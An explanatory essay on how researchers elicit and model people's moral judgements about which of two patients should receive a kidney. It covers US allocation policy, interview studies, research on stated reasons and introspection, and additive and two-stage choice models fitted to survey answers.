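# Eliciting and modelling people's moral reasoning, and how personal experience and ties to a patient change it

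## What it means to elicit and model moral reasoning

When two patients need a kidney and only one is available, people who hear the facts can say which patient should have it and why. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science collect these answers and try to work out the reasoning behind them. Some also fit computer models to the answers, hoping that a machine could give the answer a particular person or community would have given. Some study how the answers change when, for example, people learn a patient's name and story, the patient is their own brother, or they have had the same illness as the patient.

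A question from a real survey shows what this involves. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, described pairs of fictional kidney patients to people on an online survey platform and asked "which of two patients should receive the kidney when only one is available". One of the pairs, slightly simplified, looked like this:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
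|---|---|---|
| Years of life the patient would gain | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |

The full version also gave each patient's weight category and the number of hours a week they could probably work after the transplant. The simplified pair leaves out both, so counts of participants' answers to the full question do not strictly apply to it. Even with three facts the choice is awkward, because B would get twice as many extra years out of the kidney, but A has waited two years longer and has an elderly dependent. Boerstler and colleagues chose the values to make participants disagree.

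### How the United States allocates kidneys

Patients whose kidneys have failed can stay alive on dialysis, which cleans the blood in place of the kidneys, or they can receive a transplant. According to the American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure* (2026), 830,910 Americans live with kidney failure, of whom 557,869 are on dialysis and 273,041 have a transplant. Only a minority of the people on dialysis are waiting for a kidney. On July 30, 2026, 95,492 people were on the national waiting list for one, including some who had not started dialysis. Surgeons performed 27,573 kidney transplants in 2025, using 21,052 kidneys from dead donors and 6,521 from living donors, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026).

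A patient who loses out on a kidney to someone else may die or become too sick for a transplant while waiting. In *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Lentine, Smith and colleagues followed adults who joined the waiting list between 2019 and 2021. Three years after joining, 45.3 percent had received a kidney, 28.2 percent were still waiting, 6.7 percent had died, and 19.8 percent had left the list for other reasons. In 2024, transplant programmes removed 4,901 candidates from the list because they had become too sick for the operation.

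The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for the country's transplant programmes, all of which belong to it and must follow its allocation policies, according to *Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program (KPDPP)* from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network. Mondaq's *The OPO Rule And Your Hospital's Business Model* recounts that for four decades a single federal contractor ran the transplant system together with 55 regional organisations that recover organs from donors, an arrangement the Department of Health and Human Services is now rebuilding.

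Matching kidneys from dead donors starts with two scores, which HRSA explains for patients. Each kidney has a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how long it will work compared with other kidneys. A kidney that scores 20 will probably outlast 80 percent of them. Each adult on the waiting list also has a score, which uses age, time on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants to estimate how long that person will live with a new kidney. A lower score means a longer estimated survival. Kidneys that score 20 or less go first to patients who score 20 or less, so that the kidneys expected to last longest go to the patients expected to need them longest. The patient's survival score is not used to allocate any other kidneys, according to UNOS's *Learn about EPTS*.

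The survival score only sorts patients into two broad groups. Within each group, HRSA explains, patients are ranked by points, which they get for waiting time, a close tissue match, being a child and having an immune system that would reject most kidneys, among other things. Waiting time counts most, and it includes all the time a patient has spent on dialysis, even before joining the list. Patients who are not on dialysis build up waiting time only while they are on the list and once their kidney function has dropped below a set level. Lentine and colleagues therefore describe priority as based mainly on how long a patient's organs have been failing.

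Suppose A and B are both adults, match the donated kidney equally well, and have had kidney failure for as long as they have been on the list. A then comes first for most kidneys, because A has waited longer. B could come first for the longest-lasting fifth of kidneys, if B's survival score is 20 or less and A's is higher. If B had spent three years on dialysis before joining the list, B would have six years to A's five and would come first for the other kidneys as well. A's elderly dependent is not among the factors that HRSA lists. B's salary would not help either, according to Donate Life America (2026), which promotes organ donation and tells the public that social and financial status play no part in who receives an organ.

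In the United States, written policy sets the order in which patients are offered kidneys from dead donors, so Boerstler and colleagues overstate the role of individual choice when they write that doctors or hospitals often have to decide which of several patients gets a kidney. Transplant centres still control who gets onto the list and whether to accept a kidney on offer, as the federal health department stresses in the plan summarised in Mintz's *HHS's Kidney Care Plan Puts Hospitals In The Spotlight* (2026). An answer to the question about A and B therefore bears more directly on what the rules should be than on an individual doctor's choice.

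Most living donors have a particular recipient in mind, but a willing donor often has the wrong blood type or tissue type for that person. In HRSA's example, Mary wants to give a kidney to Carlos and Amir wants to give one to Shauna, but neither donor matches the intended recipient. Mary matches Shauna and Amir matches Carlos, so both transplants can go ahead if the donors swap recipients. Exchanges can also link more than two pairs, and a donor with no particular recipient in mind can make several transplants possible. Such exchanges accounted for 23.4 percent of living-donor kidney transplants in 2024, according to Lentine and colleagues. Mary wants to help Carlos because of who he is, and she does not have to show that he has waited longer than anyone else or will live longer.

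### Judgements, reasons and the questions that bring them out

A *moral judgement* is a person's verdict on what someone ought to do, and here usually on which patient doctors should treat. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants who should get a kidney and avoided asking who they would give it to. Someone may believe that patient B should get the kidney but know that they would give it to patient A if A's elderly mother were in the room.

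*Elicitation* is any procedure that gets people to reveal their moral judgements or their reasons. It can be a long conversation or a survey that takes a few seconds per question. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports long interviews with twenty members of the American public. The most common survey question in this field is the *pairwise comparison*, which shows two patients and asks which one doctors should treat. Each recorded fact about a patient is a *feature*, and the pair above has three features.

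Pairwise comparisons differ in structure from the best-known puzzles in moral psychology. In the trolley problem, a person either sacrifices someone to save others or does nothing and lets the others die. A comparison between patients A and B doesn't include the option of doing nothing, since each answer gives one of them the kidney. Boerstler and colleagues therefore doubt that findings about sacrificial dilemmas apply to questions like theirs, and they add that brain studies have found different processes at work in the two kinds of choice.

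The researcher also decides in advance which features describe the patients. In one of their two studies, Boerstler and colleagues used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the list, working hours and weight. In the other, they used decades of life gained, child dependents, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis and past serious crimes. Someone who thinks criminals should go to the back of the queue could express that view only in the latter. Some of these features have no place in official allocation, but a survey about what ought to count has to be free to ask about them.

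Researchers can learn little from a single answer. Someone who picks A may care about the waiting time, the dependent or both, or may place little value on extra years beyond the first ten. Researchers can narrow this down by changing one feature at a time over many pairs, or they can ask the person. Asking gives them a *stated reason*, the reason a person gives for a judgement, such as "A has waited longer". The waiting time may have led the person to choose A, or the person may have felt drawn to A for some other cause and picked out the waiting time afterwards because it seemed the most respectable of the features shown. Asking again does not settle which happened, because the second answer is also a stated reason.

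### Patients with names, and patients one knows

A and B have no names, faces or histories. An *identified patient* is a particular person in need, rather than a number in a statistic, whom the judge (the person making the judgement) usually meets through a name, a picture or a story. If we call A "Ruth" and add a photograph and a paragraph about the father she looks after, A becomes an identified patient, although the three figures in the table stay the same. But if the paragraph mentions that nobody else can care for her father, it also adds a fact, and a judge who moves towards Ruth may be responding to that fact rather than to her being identified. An experiment on the effect of stories has to separate these two effects.

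A *personal tie* is a relationship between the judge and the patient, such as kinship, friendship or acquaintance. *Partiality* means giving someone more weight because of their relation to oneself, and impartiality means not doing so. A judge can have a tie to a patient without being partial. If Ruth's brother chooses her, for example, he may do so because he knows how badly their father needs her. One way to tell is to ask what he would say about a stranger with exactly the same facts. If he would give the stranger the same weight, his choice reflects what he knows about Ruth's situation rather than partiality.

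Personal experience can affect a judgment even when the judge has no tie to either patient. A judge who spent four years on dialysis may give more weight to A's five years of waiting than other people do. He may be biased in favour of people like himself, or he may know what those years are like, as other judges don't.

### Three aims of a model

People build models of moral judgement for different purposes, which are easy to confuse. One is to predict a person's verdict, such as which of two patients they will choose. Another is to reproduce the steps that take the person from the patients' features to the choice. A model could also be used to find the verdict the person would endorse on reflection, with better information and time to notice mistakes. A model can succeed at any one of these and fail at the others.

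Suppose a respondent always chooses the patient who has waited longest. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one dependent and has waited 5 years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited 3 years. The respondent picks A. A model that awards 1 point for each year of life gained, 5 for each dependent and 3 for each year of waiting also picks A, by 30 points (10 + 5 + 15) to 29 (20 + 0 + 9). The model predicts her choice correctly but reaches it by a completely different process, and this difference could stay hidden over many pairs. It would show if B's gain rose from 20 years to 25, because B's score would rise to 34 and the model would switch to B, while the respondent would still pick A for having waited longer.

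A model can also contain exactly the respondent's rule and still mispredict her choice. If she is tired one evening and reads the table too fast, she may click on B when the model, following her rule, predicts A. Whether this counts against the model depends on what it is for.

Keswani and colleagues explicitly distinguish verdict from process. They argue that earlier critics mostly asked whether a person and a machine would reach the same judgement, and paid little attention to whether they would reach it in the same way. They want a model to capture the "normative essence" of moral decision-making, by which they mean how people handle the facts they find morally relevant, form informed preferences and deliberately combine them. The model need not reproduce slips in applying a well-considered rule. They think a match in process can matter even more than a match in verdicts, partly because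 people trust an AI less when they cannot see how it decides, and partly because people expect it to justify its decisions as a human would. These are good reasons to want a process that people can inspect, but weaker reasons to want the respondent's own process. Anyone can inspect the points model above and justify its choice of A in one line of arithmetic, even though she does not decide that way.

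People's hopes for such models can also conflict. Keswani and colleagues report three from the literature: decisions that fit the individual's values, gains in speed and scale, and relief from the limits of human thinking. Accurate predictions are enough for a hospital that only wants speed, but not for someone who hopes to get past human limitations, because a model that perfectly predicted a person's answers would also reproduce the ones they gave when tired.

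A model can also reproduce someone's reasoning accurately and still differ from what she would conclude on reflection. Suppose the respondent learns how the official clock works, and that B had already spent three years on dialysis before joining the list. She may well decide that she had cared about time spent ill all along, and that B should have the kidney. A model that had correctly predicted both her choice of A and the rule behind it would still give the kidney to A. It is harder to tell whether someone would endorse their own partiality on reflection. If Ruth's brother gives her extra weight, an accurate model of him will too. On reflection he might be ashamed of this, or he might say that a brother who felt no such pull would be a worse person, and his survey answers don't show which.

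It is also unclear what reflection should consist of. More facts would presumably help, and more time or a conversation with someone who disagrees might too. But a week on a dialysis ward could move the same person towards A, while an hour with survival statistics could move her towards B. Whoever builds a model of her reflective judgement has to decide which of these to give her, or in what order to give her both.

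## The reasons people give, and experiments that test them

The simplest way to find out how someone chose between two patients is to ask. Keswani and colleagues asked their twenty interviewees by video call in the first half of 2024, after recruiting them through Prolific, an online survey platform. Some had personal experience of kidney disease. Thirteen were women, the average age was 38, and the group leaned liberal. Twenty interviews are enough to find kinds of reasoning that a survey would miss, but too few to show how common each kind is among Americans.

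### What should count

At the start of each interview, the interviewer explained that dialysis takes many hours several times a week, that it can lead to infections, depression and other complications, and that people on it live 5 to 10 years on average. Interviewees then imagined that a hospital had put them on a committee to write new rules for allocating kidneys, with no existing rules to follow. They first said which features of a patient should and should not count, and the interviewer brought up any of nine listed features they had not mentioned. Next, they thought aloud while choosing between the two patients in each of three pairs. At the end, they discussed whether AI should help with such decisions.

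Almost all of them ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without being prompted, and almost all said early on that age should count. They disagreed about most other factors.

| Feature | Why some interviewees counted it | Why others rejected it or hesitated |
|---|---|---|
| Age and years of life gained | Younger patients have more life ahead and fewer complications | It discriminates by age, and nobody can guarantee the extra years |
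| Dependents | More people benefit from the transplant | It is medically irrelevant and unfair to people without children |
| Smoking and drinking | They suggest how the patient will treat the new kidney, or that the patient is to blame | They lie in the past, and the patient may have had treatment |
| Serious crimes | Past wrongdoing weakens a patient's claim | They are medically irrelevant, and using them could worsen existing biases |
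| Obesity | It affects the outcome of surgery, or reflects on the patient's responsibility | It may come from genes or social circumstances |
| Working hours after the transplant | They indicate quality of life or a contribution to society | They tie a kidney to productivity |

Two people who think the same feature should count may want to use it differently. Someone who worries that a smoker will damage the new kidney has little reason to hold smoking against a patient who quit ten years ago, but someone who thinks smokers brought the illness on themselves may still hold it against that patient.

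Interviewees also gave several reasons for considering waiting time. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and some thought that people should get their turn, which implies that every year in the queue should count the same. But four interviewees (P2, P6, P7 and P18 in Keswani et al.) cared about the wait only once it reached 5 to 10 years, because they had just heard in the briefing that people on dialysis live about that long. They might have chosen a different threshold if they had heard a different figure, or no threshold if they had heard none.

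### From features to a choice

A short computer script built the first pair around two features that the interviewee had already called important, one favouring each patient, and kept everything else equal. Everyone then saw the same two further pairs, which Keswani and colleagues took from the survey by Boerstler and colleagues because many people there had changed their answers when they saw the same pair again. The interviewees' remarks match these values:

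| | Second pair: A | Second pair: B | Third pair: A | Third pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Dependents | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Years waiting | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | normal | overweight | underweight | obese |

The third pair is the one described earlier. The interviews added past serious crimes as a sixth feature and used the term "dependents" where the survey had specified elderly dependents.

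Fourteen of the twenty participants chose A in the second pair, and at least three of them reasoned differently from one another. P4 didn't care about working hours and refused to consider the waiting list. Everything P4 cared about (dependents, years of life and weight) favoured A, so P4 decided quickly. P15 gave A three points, for dependents, years of life and weight, and B two, for working hours and waiting time. P15 added that dependents and years of life should count for more anyway.

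P18 used *editing rules*, which simplify the features before the patients are compared. P18 ignored time on the waiting list because a two-year gap seemed small. P18 also treated dependents as a yes-or-no feature, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Both patients had dependents, so that feature did not separate them, and P18 chose A based on years of life. Ten of the twenty interviewees used thresholds or other rules under which an extra unit of a feature does not always count the same.

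An editing rule may well not change which patient a person chooses. If P18 had counted each dependent, A would still have won, by a wider margin. To detect the rule, a researcher would need a pair in which the patient with more dependents does worse on something else. If A had two dependents and would gain 20 years, while B had one and would gain 25, P18 should pick B, but someone who counts every dependent might well pick A.

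Interviewees found the third pair harder, and twelve of them chose A. In the survey, 52.9 percent of answers to this pair went to A. P5 found the choice really difficult and, unable to decide otherwise, chose B for the longer life. P13 thought the two patients' good and bad points cancelled out, and chose A, who had waited longer. P14 also chose A, but because of the dependent. The interviewer had not said that the dependent was elderly, and P14 imagined a child who, with ten more years, would lose a parent as a young adult rather than in childhood. B's longer gain then mattered less to P14, who still admitted that they would lose some sleep over the decision.

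P13 and P14 both chose A, but their answers would differ if the facts changed. If B had waited six years, only P13 should switch to B. If A had no dependent, only P14 would lose the reason for choosing A. If a survey recorded only "A" for both, we would predict that they agree in these cases too.

Most interviewees ranked features in some way, some more strictly than others. P4 put years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close, a rule that favours B in the third pair. P3 valued waiting time but was willing to set it aside for someone with a year left to live. P15 used the most important feature to break ties in points. For P2 and P11, the importance of one feature depended on another. They thought child dependents mattered only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough to make that likely.

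P17's explanation is harder to accept because it does not fit the two pairs in question. When asked whether waiting time had mattered more in the third pair than in the second, P17 said that it had, because the patients were now closer in dependents and expected years. Keswani and colleagues take this as an example of a factor's importance depending on context. But the gap in dependents was one in both pairs, and the gap in expected years was larger in the third pair (ten) than in the second (five). P17 may have been thinking of the first pair, or may have given waiting time more weight for some other reason and explained it badly.

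After the choices, interviewees rated five descriptions of how people decide. Most thought the best match was giving each feature a *weight*, a number for how much it counts, and adding or comparing the weights. A string of if-then rules came second, and both rated higher than going with one's gut, avoiding regret or seeking satisfaction. But nobody who favoured weights could give precise ones, and many confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Keswani and colleagues learned more from what people said while choosing, and researchers have since tried building rules like P18's into models.

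Four interviewees changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered. P13 first said that working hours should not count, then felt in the second pair that they did seem to matter, as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some wanted more information before deciding. Missing information can make answers vary, because an interviewee who pictures a small child one day and an elderly father another day is in effect judging two different patients.

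### Distrust of one's own leaning

P12, P14 and P16 were uneasy about features on which they suspected they were biased. Parents, for example, worried that they favoured patients with dependents because they had children themselves. These interviewees hoped that an AI could be more objective. P3 instead wanted a computer to "do the cold math" so that P3 could follow the result without feeling guilty.

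Thirteen of the twenty thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and seventeen urged caution, so at least ten held both views. Some imagined software that would only filter patients by preset criteria or carry out a strategy chosen by human experts. Others imagined a more intelligent system, free of human prejudice. Participants' worries included errors and bias against marginalised groups. P10 was most frightened by the thought of a system that had no empathy and no longer saw that a person's life has value. P8 objected that an AI would not share P8's thought process and might rank the priorities differently. Many wanted humans to supervise the system, and several wanted a human to make the final decision.

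The interviewer had told everyone at the start that the project was exploring how AI could help, which may have encouraged polite enthusiasm. The interviewees also gave these opinions in 2024, mostly about systems they had to imagine. But the discomfort of P12, P14 and P16 depends little on the technology. A parent who calls the pull towards patients with children a bias would want it taken out of any model of their choices, as would a brother ashamed of favouring Ruth. P8 would presumably object if anyone removed such a pull without asking.

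### Patients and kidney doctors

Keswani and colleagues interviewed people who mostly had no stake in the answer, whereas Gibbons, Cinnirella and colleagues (2017), in *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation*, interviewed 36 people in the United Kingdom who were waiting for a kidney or had already received one. Most wanted priority for younger patients and for those who matched the kidney well, and thought that long waits deserved less priority than the British scheme gave them. They also raised the question of whether parents of dependent children should come first and whether people with substance abuse problems should come later, so the disputes that divide the general public were unsettled among patients too.

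Keswani and colleagues also summarise two Australian studies led by Allison Tong. In one, from 2012, patients and transplant recipients named medical and demographic features as relevant but disagreed about how to balance the benefit from a transplant against equal access. In the other, from 2011, kidney doctors prioritised the patient's health and preferred to leave wider social questions to policymakers. That preference is sensible for doctors, who have to treat the patients they see, but it means we may learn less than we would hope from interviews with them about dependents or past crimes. None of these studies examined how people combine the features they name into a choice.

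### Judgements that outlive their reasons

All of this evidence consists of stated reasons, and psychologists have long doubted that stated reasons are the real ones. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a famous unpublished manuscript by Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000), reports interviews with thirty American undergraduates about several stories. In one, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience and keep it secret. Most students said that this was wrong, and the interviewer then argued with their reasons. If a student mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, he pointed out that the siblings used contraception and that the story excludes emotional harm. Many students gave up one reason after another but kept the judgement, and some admitted that they could not explain it. This happened much less with a standard dilemma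 about a man who steals a drug to save his dying wife. On Haidt's reading, a quick feeling had produced the judgement about Julie and Mark, and the reasons came afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that the students may have had good reasons that the interviewer refused to accept. In their studies, many people did not believe that the siblings' behaviour was as harmless as the story claims. Many also thought that incest violates a moral norm and is wrong whether or not it harms anyone. When Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone who endorsed either reason, hardly anyone still counted as dumbfounded.

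McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalizations*, thought this was too lenient, because agreeing with a reason supplied by a researcher does not show that a person's judgement is based on it. They therefore excluded only participants who had also given the reason in their own words. In two of their three studies, they also checked whether participants applied the same reasoning about harm to other situations. Few participants passed all the tests, and some still condemned the act while choosing an answer that admitted they had no reason.

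I find the stricter test the more useful one for kidney choices, because it tells an interviewer what to look for.

P13 passes part of this test, having mentioned waiting time unprompted. Three pairs are too few to tell whether P13 would also choose the patient who had waited longest in other close calls. Dumbfounding is also harder to detect in kidney comparisons than in the Julie and Mark story, because the table offers the judge five or six respectable reasons. Hardly anyone will be lost for words, including people whose judgement didn't come from any of those reasons.

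People may also find some influences on their moral judgments easier to name than others. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, gave online participants pairs of stories about harm that differed in a single respect. People judged harm more severely if someone caused it by acting rather than by failing to act, if it was a means to a goal rather than a side effect, and if it involved physical contact. When asked to justify the difference between their two answers, about four in five could do so adequately for action and about three in five for contact, but only about a third could for means versus side effects. Some of those who identified physical contact did not think it should matter, just as the interviewees who worried about parental bias did not endorse their own leaning towards dependents.

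### Explaining a choice one did not make

In experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers secretly swap a person's answer and ask for an explanation. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes the classic version, in which participants pick the more attractive of two faces and then justify the choice.

 On some trials the experimenter hands over the face they rejected, and they explain why it is the more attractive one.

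Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a paper survey. A glued slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, so someone who had condemned an act now appeared to have permitted it. The experimenter asked participants to read these answers aloud and explain them. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer at least once.

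So people can fluently explain a judgement they never made. This doesn't show that their ordinary explanations are equally unfounded. The participants saw a false record that appeared to be in their own handwriting, and many general moral statements can be argued either way. A person who reads that she agreed may honestly look for reasons to agree and find some. The title of the work on faces and confabulation also ties the effect to decisions with weak internal support. If the same is true of choices about who gets a kidney, explanations of the third pair, where P5 could barely decide, deserve more suspicion than P4's explanation of the quick choice in the second.

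### How well people know their own weights

A trick can show that people's explanations are sometimes wrong, but measuring how often they are right requires a different kind of study. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make a hundred choices, each between two homes to rent described by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had put on each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts: deciding on one attribute alone, giving equal weight to every attribute they considered, or noting which home was better on an attribute but not by how much. P5's choice of the longer life resembles the first shortcut, and P15's count of points combines the other two.

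The researchers separately estimated each person's weights and shortcuts by fitting models to the hundred choices. They then correlated the fitted weights with the reported ones, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. About half the participants in the studies of homes had apparently used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without such people, the three averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

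People knew less about their method. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly reported the full combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with 17 percent expected from guessing. Even so, these results fit poorly with the view, which Morris and colleagues trace to Nisbett and Wilson, that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and make up their explanations afterwards.

Participants could have inferred their weights from memories of their choices, as an outsider might. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing each participant's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers' correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants' own. Observers could therefore learn a good deal from the choices, but participants usually knew more. The researchers think this advantage probably comes from introspection,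 though they acknowledge that private memories of similar choices could contribute.

The correlation surprised decision scientists. When the team described the studies of homes to 147 of them, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. They were almost exactly right about the share of participants who would report their shortcuts correctly, predicting 36 percent.

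Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the researchers' measures reliably predicted it, including questionnaires about how much insight people think they have into themselves. Interviewers therefore cannot identify trustworthy explanations by listening for people who seem self-aware.

A kidney comparison and the task with homes both show two options in a table and ask for a choice, but people may be more embarrassed to admit preferring patients like themselves than preferring a large kitchen. Morris and colleagues warn that in social choices people may not want to know about their biases, or may know about them and not report them. They had also told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose. Their models assumed that attributes do not interact, so the high correlations do not show that people can accurately report a rule such as P2's,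 which counts dependents only if they are young.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) compares people's stated reasons with their choices about kidney allocation. The study is mainly about how answers change over several sessions, but at the end the researchers asked the 132 people who had completed all five to explain their decisions. Participants scored how strongly each of eight features had influenced them, ranked the features and, if they wished, described their strategy in words. The researchers then compared these reports with the importance of each feature in models fitted to the same person's answers.

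Keswani, Cousins and colleagues compared groups of participants and gave no overall accuracy figure to compare with the 0.80 for homes. Oddly, the gap between scores and fitted importance seems to have been widest among the people who answered repeated questions most consistently. The researchers suggest that these people relied on very few features but scored several more as important. The difference between groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the groups did not differ significantly in how well their rankings or written descriptions matched the models.

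The scoring scale may be partly responsible. Suppose a woman decides almost entirely on years of life, and the fitted model assigns that feature 90 percent of the importance. She gives it the top score of 3 and gives three other features a 1 each because she glanced at them. Years of life then receives 3 of her 6 points, or 50 percent, so her report looks badly wrong even though she ranked the right feature first. People may also score a feature by how much they think it ought to count, a confusion the interviewers also ran into when they asked about strategies.

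### What an interview can establish

Interviews can reveal reasons that people's choices alone do not. Nobody could have worked out from P14's answer that P14 was picturing a child growing up, or from P18's answer that one bereaved child seemed to matter as much as two. Interviews also show which influences on their own judgment people reject. The small sample of twenty people matters little for these purposes, because a single clear case is enough to show that a kind of reasoning exists and that a model may need to allow for it.

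Further choices can test whether the reason produced the judgement. P13's explanation implies that P13 will switch to B once B has waited longer than A, and P14's implies that P14 will not. A researcher can show both of them a pair in which B has waited longer, preferably days later and mixed in with many other pairs. If P13 still chooses A, waiting time was probably not P13's only reason. If P13 switches, the explanation has passed a test it could have failed, which is better evidence than how fluently P13 gave it. However, four interviewees changed their minds about a feature partway through, so the researcher should also ask which features P13 now thinks are relevant, in case the interview changed P13's rule.

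Asking more questions will not reveal much about influences that people don't notice or would be ashamed to admit. Few people would say they chose Ruth because they saw her photograph, and her brother may sincerely cite her years of waiting rather than their relationship. To find the photograph's effect, researchers have to show it to only some people, give everyone the same facts about Ruth, and compare the two groups' choices.

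## Models fitted to choices between patients

To model how someone chooses between patients, a researcher chooses which patient features to include, shows the person many pairs of patients, usually with random feature values, and records the choices. The researcher then assumes a general form for the person's rule, and a computer finds the numbers that make the rule fit those choices. A common form is an *additive model*, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to give each patient a score.

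### From answers to weights

People waver, so the patient with the higher score doesn't have to win every time. The model turns the gap between the two scores into a probability, usually with a formula that takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. When the scores come from features, it is a form of logistic regression:

log odds of choosing A = the sum, over all features, of weight × (A's value − B's value)

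The odds of choosing A are the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the sum *s* is 0, both patients are equally likely to be chosen, and a positive sum makes A the more likely choice. The probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Here is the pair from the start, with weights invented for the example:

| | A | B | A − B | Invented weight | Contribution |
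|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 | −10 | 0.10 | −1.0 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.50 | +0.5 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | +2 | 0.15 | +0.3 |

The sum is −0.2, so the model gives a probability of 0.45 that this person will choose A. B's ten extra years of life count for slightly more than A's dependent and longer wait together. The weights also imply that this person treats one dependent as worth five years of life, and a year on the list as worth a year and a half.

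In a real study, researchers estimate the weights from the person's answers. The weights above give A a probability of 0.45 and B a probability of 0.55. For each answer, the computer takes the probability of the option the person chose. It multiplies these probabilities together and looks for the weights that make the product largest. The size of the weights depends partly on how consistent the person is. Doubling all three would keep the exchange rates the same but move the sum to −0.4 and the probability of A from 0.45 to 0.40. Someone who wavers a lot will therefore get smaller weights than someone who applies the same priorities every time.

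Researchers usually fit the model to some of the answers and test it on the rest. Its *accuracy* is the share of these held-back choices that it predicts correctly. Without this test, a model that had only memorised the person's answers would look perfect.

### What an additive model leaves out

Suppose this person ignores differences in waiting time of less than three years, much as the interviewee P18 ignored a gap of two. The 0.3 for A's longer wait then drops out of the sum, which falls to −0.5, and the probability of choosing A falls to 0.38. No single weight for waiting can reproduce this rule, because the right weight is 0 for gaps of two years and 0.15 for gaps of four. Fitting the model to the person's answers would produce a weight between the two, which is wrong for both gaps.

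Additive models have the same trouble with P18's other rule, which counts any number of dependents as one, because they must give a second dependent as much weight as the first. They also miss interactions, where the importance of one feature depends on another. Suppose someone gives a dependent a weight of 0.5 if the patient is young and 0 if the patient is old. An additive model fitted to equal numbers of young and old patients might estimate a single weight near 0.25, which is too low for young patients and too high for old ones.

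Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, reviewed 277 studies and concluded that conventional choice models will probably give misleading results about moral decisions. They argue that people often rely on rules of thumb and emotions, and may respect one patient's right to care even when this lowers the total benefit. Someone who treats that right as absolute would not trade it for any number of life-years, but an additive model always implies an exchange rate and can only approximate the right with a very large weight. Smeele and colleagues suggest combining choice models with machine learning, which can find patterns that nobody specified in advance. However, the most flexible methods produce models that are hard to interpret.

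### Editing the features before adding them

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to build a readable model that allows for rules like P18's. Their model first applies an editing rule to each feature of each patient, such as ignoring it, counting any number of dependents as one, or giving each further year of life less value than the one before. It then adds up each patient's edited values and compares the two totals. An editing rule can also depend on another feature of the same patient, for example by counting dependents only when the patient is young. They fitted each person's rules using only that person's choices.

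Cousins and colleagues justify this structure with a handful of axioms about how a person's choices fit together. They assume that it makes no difference which patient appears first, and that we can calculate how often someone picks A over C if we know how often they pick A over B and B over C. They also assume that we can calculate the effect of changing two features from the effects of changing each separately, except where a designated feature, such as age, alters how the others count. A more technical axiom is that for any patient and any probability, there is another patient who produces that probability of being chosen. Cousins and colleagues prove that anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if they were adding up edited features and comparing the totals. If every editing rule only multiplies a feature by a weight, and the logistic formula converts the totals into a probability,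 the result is the additive model above.

These assumptions are weaker than those of classical choice theory, but they still rule out a person who ignores gaps of less than three years. If three patients differ only in having waited 7, 5 and 3 years, this person is indifferent between the first two and between the last two, and so picks each of them half the time. If those two probabilities determined the choice between the patients who waited 7 and 3 years, that probability would also be one half, as it would be for three identical patients. But this person does notice the four-year gap, and a weight of 0.15 makes the probability of choosing the patient who waited 7 years 0.65. The fitted models edit each patient's waiting time separately, so they cannot represent a rule about the gap between two patients, such as the one P18 applies to the waiting list, though they can represent how P18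 treats dependents.

Cousins and colleagues tested their models on choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected, using 15 people from the study with four features and 40 from the study with five. The average participant gave more than 300 answers. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70 percent of the answers and holding back the rest. They also invented five decision-makers with known rules and simulated 1,000 choices for each. The table shows average accuracy in percent for four kinds of model. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, while a neural network can learn very complicated patterns but is hard to interpret.

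| Model | Four features | Five features | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (logistic) | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Two-stage | 90 | 90 | 89 |

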